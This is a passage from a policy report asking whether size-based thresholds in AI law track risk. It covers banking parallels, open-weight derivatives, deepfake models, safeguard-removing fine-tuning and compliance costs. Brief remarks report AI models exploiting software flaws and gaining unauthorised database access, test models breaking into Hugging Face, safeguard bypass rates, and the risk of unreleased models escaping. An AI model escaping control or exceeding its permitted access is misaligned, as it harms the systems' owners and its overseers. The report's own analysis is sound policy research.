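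Smaller banks can be exceptions. *Systemic Risk and Bank Size*, a study of American and European banks from 2004 to 2012, finds that common measures of systemic risk mostly follow size. When it standardises the measure, Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, ranks near the top as much as a year before its rescue. A regulator who looked only at the biggest banks would have overlooked Northern Rock, where depositors queued outside branches in 2007.

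Bank regulators also benefit from measures of size that tend to agree. Federal Reserve staff found that, from 2005 to 2018, American banks' total assets had a correlation of over 90 per cent with their trading assets, a rough measure of complexity. Ranking banks by either therefore produces much the same list, whereas the choice of measure matters much more in AI.

### Harm that grows with the number of users

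Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice to one user in a million each year. With a billion users it harms 1,000 people. With 100,000 users the expected number is a tenth of a person, or one victim every ten years. The general rule is

expected victims = number of users × chance of harm per user

The banking argument applies well to this kind of harm. A safeguard that halves the injuries caused by the fault prevents 500 a year at the large developer and one every twenty years at the small one, so it makes sense to ask the large developer to spend much more on finding the fault.

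The small developer could still do as much damage as the large one if its product were much more harmful per user. To harm 1,000 of its 100,000 users, the product would need a fault that hurts one in a hundred, and somebody would probably notice that. But a product for a vulnerable group, such as people with eating disorders, could be far more dangerous per user than a general chatbot. To compare the two developers, a legislator has to know the rate of harm as well as the number of users.

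Counting users isn't simple either. A developer may sell its model to a software company that builds it into a product for hospitals. The developer has one customer, the software company has 300, and the hospitals may have millions of patients. If the model fails, all of them can suffer, and hospitals that depend on it may have no substitute ready. This dependence is AI's closest parallel to the services that make a large bank hard to replace, and it doesn't show up in the developer's headcount or its list of direct customers.

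Revenue is a passable guide to this harm, because popular products usually earn money. But it understates the reach of a developer whose free product has many users, and it overstates the reach of one that sells a few expensive contracts.

### Harm that needs only one capable model

The number of users matters in a different way if the danger is that somebody uses a model to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. A model that cannot help with such an attack is harmless in this respect however many people use it. If the model can help, one successful attacker may be enough. Let m be the share of users who would carry out such an attack and N the number of users. If users act independently, then

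chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − m)^N

With one attacker per million users, the chance of at least one attack is about 10 per cent for a developer with 100,000 users, 63 per cent for one with a million, and almost 100 per cent for one with ten million. Growing from ten million users to a billion barely changes the chance of a first attack, although it could bring more attacks afterwards.

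Attackers choose which model to use, whereas the formula assumes they are spread at random among all users. If ten attackers look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards, all ten may go to the same small developer. Its few users would then be far more dangerous, on average, than a large developer's users. A size threshold could make this worse if it led large developers to block dangerous requests while small developers with equally capable models kept answering them.

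AI developers' incentives also differ from those of banks. Laeven and colleagues note that creditors lend cheaply to very large banks because they expect the state to rescue them, which encourages the banks to borrow more and take bigger risks. A larger bank can therefore do more damage and also tends to be less careful. Shavell's argument about defendants who cannot pay implies that, among AI developers, those with few assets have less reason to be careful.

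The average small developer is still not as dangerous as a leading laboratory, because most small developers have no model that could help with a catastrophe. But once a small developer does have one, its low revenue or small staff provides little protection.

### Harm inside the developer

The attack on Hugging Face showed that a developer can be dangerous before it has released anything. Thieves might also steal an unreleased model's parameters. The number of customers is irrelevant to these risks, because an unreleased model has no customers.

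Unreleased models can be considerably more capable than released ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, identifies three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, in charts the company published on 4 December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on a combined measure of capability. OpenAI had published a similar chart in November that included one of its own unreleased models.

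Even a model with no customers could do harm if it escaped or if a thief copied it. How likely this is depends on the developer's security, how many agents the developer lets the model run, and what permissions those agents have.

A developer's size increases some risks and reduces others. If each employee with access to a model's parameters has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, a developer with 20 such employees faces about a 0.02 per cent risk of theft a year, and one with 2,000 faces about a 2 per cent risk. A large developer also has more computers on which a misbehaving model could run copies of itself. But it can afford a security team and can separate duties so that no one employee can take everything, while a laboratory of 20 people may give everyone the same password. Once the parameters are stolen, the harm depends on what the model can do and how many chips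 the thief has.

Revenue is a poor measure of this sort of danger, as Safe Superintelligence shows. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded the company in 2024, and it announced at the start that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. By the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. That would pay for the rented chips to train about 20 models of 10^26 operations, at the earlier estimate of $140 million each, if the company spent the money on nothing else. A laboratory that kept to this plan could train very capable models for years without reaching California's revenue threshold, and so without having to report to the state on the risks of using them internally.

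### Whether capability follows size

For the last two kinds of harm, size is useful only if it helps identify capable models. The largest developers generally have the best models of the day, but a model that was the best two years ago may still be good enough for a serious attack. Justifying a size threshold therefore requires evidence that smaller developers will not soon build a model as capable as that older one.

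Training compute was highly concentrated in the years when it best predicted capability. Kumar and Manning (2025) analysed a database of notable models in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. About 90 per cent of the 2023 compute in their data went into models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which alone accounted for more than a third.

The database leaves out many small models because it includes only those that are widely used, heavily cited, expensive or otherwise notable. This probably matters little, since even a thousand missing models of 10^22 operations each would add only about 7 per cent to the total.

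These figures less clearly show concentration among large companies, because they describe models, and one company may have trained several of them. Training a model "within a factor of ten" of Gemini Ultra also took only 5 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $7 million at the chip prices assumed earlier, an amount a start-up can pay after one good round of funding.

The largest model's share of compute indicates how many developers can compete. If one training run uses half of the compute that goes into released models in a year, at most two developers can train at that scale. If it uses 5 per cent, up to 20 can in principle. GPT-3 used 46 per cent in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15 per cent in 2022. Kumar and Manning expected more developers at the largest scale and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of recent arrivals. Inflection is an awkward example because a company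 can reach that scale without staying there, and Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

They also forecast how many public models will cross fixed thresholds for training compute. About 30 had used more than 10^25 operations by April 2025, and two had used more than 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one. If the threshold instead moved with the largest model, covering every model within a factor of ten of its training compute, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 or so new models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload stable, but older models would drop out of the category while remaining as dangerous as before.

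### The falling price of a given capability

Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a model costs C today and a small developer has a budget of B, the developer can afford to match it after

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(6) years

A developer with $5 million could match a $140 million model in a little under two years. If the improvement were only threefold a year, it would take about three. The costs would fall as follows, with no allowance for cheaper chips:

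| Years later | Operations needed, at sixfold a year | Cost, at sixfold a year | Cost, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | $47 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million | $16 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 | $5.2 million |

This arithmetic holds only if the small developer knows the best methods. AI laboratories keep many of them secret, so an outsider may lag behind the trend. The cost of the capability that matters may also fall faster or slower than the average. For example, the cost of training a model to find software flaws could fall faster than the cost of training one in laboratory biology, for which there may be less good data.

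Distillation lets a developer train a model on another model's outputs without knowing how its creators trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its large reasoning model. The smaller models became much better at mathematics without reinforcement learning of their own. If each example ran to 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a developer paid $10 per million tokens, the whole set would cost $80,000. The smaller models learn only part of what the large one can do, because the examples cover only some subjects, and the large model's owner may notice the copying and cut the customer off. Even so, copying costs a small fraction of what the original research did.

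*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* gave another reason to expect more competitors. In early 2025, Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching a ceiling because developers were running out of good text. One estimate put the world's stock at around 300 trillion tokens, of which leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion. If the largest developers could not get past the ceiling by spending more, rivals would have time to catch up, and progress would depend on ideas that smaller firms might also have.

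The new figures from the laboratories are evidence that pretraining has not stalled. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model improved markedly on its predecessors' pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that overall progress has accelerated too, with the best score on its combined index rising almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Smaller developers may therefore be reaching older levels of ability while the largest pull further ahead.

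Whether that lead makes the public safer depends on the danger. In computer security, defenders with a much better model may find and fix a flaw before an attacker with last year's model can exploit it. A better model does much less to help a patient already infected with an engineered virus.

### What Anthropic's compute figures add

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations seems at first to support the case that small companies can reach the frontier. According to 机器之心, McCandlish added that many used far fewer. On LessWrong, backslashN concluded that this was very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such plan would let developers publish better training methods because authorities would monitor every chip cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough, someone could use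 the methods dangerously without being monitored. backslashN thought this would soon be possible and wondered whether it already was.

The conclusion is plausible for a developer that has the methods, but a start-up with only enough chips for one of Anthropic's training runs might not have been able to produce the same model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it to test ideas, most of which never become a product. Kumar and Manning assume in their forecast that only 40 per cent of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 goes into training released models, with the rest going to experiments and running models for users.

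A threshold based on research spending is therefore good at identifying the first developer to reach a capability, but it gets steadily worse at identifying later ones once the method spreads.

### The same companies on different scales

Legislators have several measures of size to choose from, and these can produce quite different rankings. Consider four invented companies:

| | Yearly revenue | Employees | Yearly AI research spending | Largest training run | Users |
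|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $30 billion | 5,000 | $20 billion | 3 × 10^26 | 1 billion |
| Research laboratory with no product | None | 60 | $1.2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | None |
| App company that adapts others' models | $600 million | 150 | $50 million | 10^23 | 40 million |
| Retail group with a small laboratory | $20 billion | 100,000 | $100 million | 3 × 10^25 | 2 million |

The research laboratory ranks last by revenue, headcount and users, but second by spending and compute. The retail group ranks first by headcount and second by revenue, although its models are relatively modest. The app company ranks second by users and last by research spending.

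California would treat the research laboratory as a frontier developer but not a large one, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger of $1 billion a year would apply to it in full. The app company would have no duties under either test, even though a faulty product could hurt its 40 million users. Neither test covers the danger of bad advice to those users. If the danger is that someone steals a very capable model, both tests correctly exclude the app company, but only the spending test gives the research laboratory the extra duties.

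Headcount seems the least useful measure for any of these harms. A company can employ thousands of warehouse workers who never touch a model. AI agents make headcount an even worse guide to how much work a laboratory can do, since a team of 60 with enough computing power may run thousands of experiments. Headcount may still indicate whether a company has the staff to fill in forms, but that affects the cost of compliance, not the harm the company can cause.

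The research laboratory is hypothetical but plausible. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in mid-2025 before it had released a product. Like Safe Superintelligence, it was then large by investors' measures but very small by sales.

Combining measures can correct some of these mistakes, depending on how the law joins them. If a developer needs both high revenue and high spending to count as large, the law misses the research laboratory. If either is enough, the law covers the laboratory but may also cover the retail group. Legislators should prefer "or" if they worry more about missing a dangerous developer than about burdening a harmless one, and "and" otherwise. The FRONTIER Act uses "and" for its higher levels, while Anthropic's framework uses "or" for developers above its compute threshold.

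### What incident records can show

Records of past harm are useful for learning what can go wrong, but much less useful for judging whether large developers are more dangerous than small ones. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects cases largely from news reports, and the OECD's monitor also relies on the news. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than about an obscure one with the same fault.

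Uneven press coverage can greatly exaggerate the gap in harm between big and small developers. Suppose a big developer's products cause 1,000 harmful incidents in a year and the press reports 20 per cent of them. Fifty small developers together cause 500, of which the press reports 2 per cent. The archive then contains 200 incidents from the big developer and ten from the small ones, a ratio of 20 to 1, when the true ratio is 2 to 1.

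Often nobody knows which developer's model was involved in a harm. Someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice can report the fraud but can rarely tell which model produced the voice. If criminals prefer models they can run privately, incident reports will leave out small and open-weight developers more often than large ones with customer records. The reports also include no catastrophes, so they are of little use in predicting which developer is most likely to cause the first.

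Most serious incidents on record involve advanced systems. The Carnegie Endowment notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and it expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. This record supports strict duties for frontier developers, but it is weak evidence that other developers' systems are safe, because researchers and officials examine frontier systems most closely.

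California's official reports will have a similar bias, because developers below the compute threshold do not have to file any. The Carnegie Endowment says the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. If reports from smaller developers also included how many people used the model and for how long, officials could compare rates of harm as well as totals.

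## Open-weight derivatives and small fine-tuners

A small firm can download a capable model that someone else paid to train, so it doesn't have to wait for training to become cheap. It can modify the model for a few hundred dollars and publish the result the same day. The damage the new version does may be unrelated to the firm's size.

### From base model to user

A derivative model modifies or builds on another model. Usually, a company first trains a base model and publishes its weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face or, for image models, Civitai. A second developer downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on its own data and uploads the new version. A third may fine-tune that version again or merge it with another model. The end user downloads one of these versions or uses it through an app whose maker never mentions the base model.

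Many derivatives are only small files of adjustments that the user loads together with the base model, so the adjustments and the base model can sit on different sites.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, some of which run to many generations. That total includes base models as well as derivatives, and the site is probably much larger now. Figures for single families better show how fast derivatives multiply. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted more than 3,000 versions of Flux, an image model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs, on Hugging Face within about six months of its release. They also cite an earlier study that found over 100,000 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, an older image model, on Civitai. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7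 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of changes away from the original.

Inexpensive further training can weaken the safeguards a developer built into a model, and the developer can't repair them on copies it no longer controls.

### Deepfakes of real people

The best-documented harm from derivative models comes from deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of real people. Hawkins and colleagues studied the models people make to produce them, starting with every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all of these models produced photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times in a little over two years. Almost 2,400 appeared in December 2024.

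The researchers then labelled 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux from both sites by hand, using each model's name and description and leaving out models that hardly anyone used. They judged 2,083 to be deepfake models, of which 96 per cent depicted women. Many of the descriptions on Civitai hinted at sexual images. Some of the subjects were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

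Download counts are a rough guide to the harm, because one person may download fifty models and use none, while another may use a single model to make thousands of pictures. The counts also leave out models that people share privately.

The 2,804 people who uploaded the "Celebrity" models were very small developers. Half had uploaded only one model, though one account had uploaded 975. Visitors could tip uploaders in the site's own currency, but the tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500, or about 50 cents per uploader, so even a one-dollar revenue threshold would probably have exempted most of them.

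SB 53 does not cover deepfake models, however many people they hurt, because it deals only with single catastrophic incidents. This does not settle whether a small fine-tuner could cause such an incident.

### Testing for severe risks

OpenAI examined this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers had usually tested whether an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, but a determined attacker would modify the model first. So, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could not have trained such a model from scratch. An attacker like that has resources closer to those of a well-funded start-up than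 to those of a hobbyist on Civitai.

The altered model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lost on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly equalled o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight rival. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

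OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open models the same extra training.

A larger difficulty is that added risk depends on what people can already download. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous capabilities than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best score has risen by 30 points. A regulator that allowed releases because each added little risk would also need a fixed limit, or it would eventually permit almost anything.

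The models in OpenAI's comparison are now well out of date. In 2025, its researchers wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex hacking operations from start to finish. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai could build complete exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) without human help. In their simulated tests, attackers got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic, which published the research, competes with Z.ai, but a federal assessment the same month also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

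Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of research summaries, describes an example from October in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. At that price an attacker doesn't need a start-up's budget, and may not need to fine-tune the model at all.

### The gap between open and closed models

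Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. He took an open model's score on a general index of ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

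Open models seem to lag somewhat further behind in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index for GLM-5.3, so its figure doesn't mean that the gap has started to widen again.

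| Ability | Date of estimate | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| General | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 6 months |
| Hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All these estimates leave out unreleased closed models.

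On the earlier estimate of falling costs, a start-up with $5 million might need nearly two years to match a leading model by training its own. If it downloads an open-weight model instead, it can have most of that ability in three to seven months. The weights are free, but the start-up has to pay for computers to run them. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, far too large for a home computer, though a firm can rent the chips by the hour. Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less.

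### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If fine-tuners can remove a safeguard, a developer might do better to build a base model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main collection. A weaker filter used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. This review used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

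The team tested the models with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary ones, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the ordinary models. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject with about 300 million tokens of scientific text. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models had still not caught up. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

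This protection has a large gap. When given a passage containing the answer, a filtered model could use it about as well as an ordinary model could. A model that can search the web might therefore find what its developer filtered out. Adding another safeguard helped, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the tests measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to plan or carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands more. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training data. The harmless research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset might require rarer expertise.

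Removing only some of the biological data from a model's training may do little to limit what it learns about biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological data in gpt-oss's training, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without those cuts. This may be because a model can learn a fact as well from seeing it fifty times as from seeing it a hundred times.

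Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried filtering on a commercial scale, removing material about cyberattacks rather than biology from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, so the failure rate doubled. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 per cent.

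The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A filter can remove facts about biological viruses and still leave a useful model, but a model that can repair software can often find ways to break it.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing a model more capable than those people could already download. By its own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. An attacker who wants the best open model for hacking can choose DeepSeek's, so one company's restraint has little effect unless its competitors also hold back.

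Filtering does even less about deepfakes. The base model needs only to be good at drawing people, and the fine-tuner supplies the face.

Compliance with a law requiring filtering would also be hard to check from outside. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with full details of its training data. An inspector would need access to that data or would have to test how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge.

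### Who answers for a modified model

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission treats this threshold as an indication that the model has changed significantly, and may revise it. If the base model poses systemic risk, a modifier who exceeds the threshold takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

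For a base model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost around $4.7 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. A company that spends $5 million on computing to teach the model Norwegian law therefore has duties as a model provider, while a fine-tuner who spends $10,000 has none, even if the change removes every safeguard.

The fraction also gives more freedom to people who modify larger models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could spend about $140 million on changes before it became the provider. The amount of computing used in a modification is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became.

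SB 53 is less clear than the guideline, which at least gives modifiers a number. The act's count of operations includes those used in a developer's later changes to an earlier model. Read broadly, a student who spends $100 fine-tuning a model above the threshold has made a new frontier model. But the act's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that the person has used or intends to use, which suggests that someone else's training run shouldn't count.

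Under the broad reading, the student would have the act's basic duties. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue that fine-tuned the same model to answer customers' questions would become a large frontier developer, with all of the act's duties. Chilson's complaint about counting the revenue of ordinary businesses would then matter a great deal, because such businesses are likely to fine-tune models.

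The narrow reading is more sensible and, given the definition's wording, more likely to prevail. It leaves the student and the supermarket with no duties under the act. The original developer, if it is large, must still assess foreseeable catastrophic risks from its model, and anyone who publishes weights can foresee that strangers will alter them. But the act doesn't explicitly require the developer to test altered versions the way OpenAI did. Lawmakers could settle both points in a few lines by counting only the computing that the modifier used and by requiring large developers to include likely modifications in their risk assessments.

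### What people do with open models

Most derivatives are harmless, and many are useful. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A hospital could run an open model on its own computers to keep patients' records in the building.

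AISI adds that a supplier can't withdraw or change an open model that a business depends on, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* is an example of such research, since outsiders can't retrain a model they can reach only through its developer's website. Open models can also be cheaper. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models.

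Defenders can use the same models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack could fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety research group, thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

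These benefits are a reason not to ban open weights generally, but they are a stronger argument against some precautions than others. The makers of the Māori speech model and the cassava app don't need information about dangerous pathogens, so they would lose almost nothing if it were filtered out. Vaccine researchers would lose something, but could ask for controlled access to a fuller model. Removing hacking skills would do more harm, because a company defending its network needs a model that can recognise an exploit.

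### Moving the duty up the chain

A size threshold applied to whoever makes the last change to a model will miss most of the people in this chain, however low lawmakers set it. Extending full safety duties to all of them would not work well either, because few hobbyists who earn 50 cents in tips will write a risk assessment, and the ones making sexual deepfakes are the least likely to try. A plain prohibition suits them better because honest fine-tuners can obey it without extra work. One example is a ban on knowingly distributing a model made for sexual images of people who haven't consented.

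For precautions that take money and skill, economists generally favour putting the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a base model cost $140 million to train and has 10,000 derivatives. Testing them all at $5,000 each would cost $50 million. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the training data took less than 1 per cent of the training compute. At that rate, filtering the base model's data would cost under $1.4 million, and every derivative would start from the safer base. The base developer can also test the worst version that an attacker could plausibly make, as OpenAI did.

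Training the most capable base models takes money, so the companies that do it are usually large in at least one respect. A size-based law can therefore reduce the danger from small fine-tuners if it makes large developers responsible for foreseeable changes to the models they publish. This differs from banking, where a bank's duties mainly concern losses on its own books, because a large developer would have to take precautions against what thousands of unrelated people might do with its model.

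The base model's developer isn't always large by the law's measure, though. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, the month it announced $31 million of early funding. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of deepfake models to Civitai jumped that month, and by December 44 per cent of the new Flux derivatives they examined there depicted real people. A revenue threshold of $500 million would have exempted the base developer and everyone downstream. For open-weight releases, download counts and tested capabilities are better triggers than revenue.

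A developer has to test an open model before publishing it because nobody can recall released weights, and later incident reports can only help with the next model. Timing matters less for a closed model, whose developer can still add a filter, ban a user or switch it off after release. American policy has so far tended to focus on closed models instead. The Next Web describes a voluntary White House framework that reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones.

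Foreign developers limit what any one country can achieve by regulating open weights. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The most capable open model on 3 December was Moonshot's, about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo, and that would still have been true if a ban had kept Amazon from publishing Ergo.

Hosting sites are a second place to act, since a few of them serve thousands of uploaders and they already count downloads. When Hawkins and colleagues did their research, Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their consent but still held almost 200 of the deepfake models. Civitai's rules were clearer about the sample pictures on its pages than about the models themselves, so an uploader could advertise a model with innocent pictures. The researchers recommend clearer rules, bans on repeat offenders and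 proof of consent before a site accepts a model of a real person. Proactive enforcement can work, since they found no models on Civitai for photorealistic images of children, which the site strictly forbade.

Revenue is a poor trigger for these duties too, because a site with modest income can distribute models millions of times. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. That threshold may be too high to cover a specialist site like Civitai, so one based on model downloads would fit better.

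The Take It Down Act, an American law of May 2025, doesn't fill the gap. It requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person depicted did not consent and asks for their removal, but it covers only published images, not the models that people use to make them on their own computers. Civitai banned models of real people the same month, under pressure from payment companies. Within weeks, users had uploaded thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face.

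## Does compliance cost small firms more?

Safety duties such as testing base models and policing uploads cost money. Bank regulators ease the rules for small firms partly because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, meaning that it doesn't grow with the firm's business. Suppose every AI developer had to run a safety programme that cost $10 million a year. The programme would take 50 per cent of annual revenue for a developer earning $20 million, 2 per cent for one earning $500 million and 0.02 per cent for one earning $50 billion.

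Most real programmes have both kinds of cost. If F is the fixed cost, R is revenue and v is the variable cost per dollar of revenue, then

compliance cost as a share of revenue = F ÷ R + v

If the programme also cost one cent per dollar of revenue, the three shares would be 51, 3 and 1.02 per cent. The smallest developer's share would then be 50 times the largest's, instead of 2,500 times. The disadvantage therefore depends on how much of the cost is fixed, which varies by type of safety work.

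### What small banks spend

Surveys of American community banks support the fixed-cost argument. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016) analysed what 469 of these banks said they had spent on compliance in 2014. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800, or 8.7 per cent of their noninterest expenses (costs other than the interest they pay). Those with $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9 per cent.

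By these averages, the larger banks had about 33 times the total expenses of the smallest ones but only 11 times the compliance costs. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, both groups would have spent the same amount on compliance. On a smooth curve through the two points, doubling a bank's expenses raises its compliance costs by about 60 per cent.

Staff accounted for more than 60 per cent of compliance costs at banks of every size. Unlike other compliance costs, legal fees made up roughly the same share of expenses at small and large banks.

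The economists found no sign that larger banks spent less because they complied less well. They checked supervisors' confidential ratings of each bank's management, and the proportion of highly rated banks tended to rise with size.

Later surveys by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) found the same pattern, though the gap varied. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* gives averages for 2014 to 2016 of nearly 10 per cent at the smallest banks and just over 5 per cent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets, a ratio of about two to one rather than three to one. *Too Small to Scale*, by CSBS staff members Siems and Ross, reports that from 2015 to 2024 the smallest quarter of banks spent 11 to 15.5 per cent of their payroll on compliance, against 6 to 10 per cent at the largest quarter. Again, only legal costs showed no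 consistent difference.

Bankers supplied all these figures and have a reason to exaggerate, but exaggeration would affect the totals more than the comparison between small and larger banks. If every bank had reported twice its true costs, the true shares in 2014 would be 4.35 and 1.45 per cent, still a ratio of three to one. The figures would overstate that ratio only if small banks exaggerated more than larger ones.

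A German study, Bauer's *Proportionalität in der Bankenregulierung* (2023), used banks' costs and profits instead of their own estimates of compliance spending, and reached a different result. It tested the common claim that small local banks cannot spread the staff and computing costs of the rules that followed the financial crisis. Size, type of bank and regulation all affected costs and profits, but Bauer could not identify any extra effect of regulation on small banks. The study therefore does not support calls for a special regime for them.

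Both findings may be right. Most small German banks belong to savings-bank or cooperative networks that share computer systems and auditors, so they may split costs that an independent American bank pays alone. A difference of a few percentage points is also hard to detect in accounts that reflect interest rates and loan losses.

### The firms in the middle

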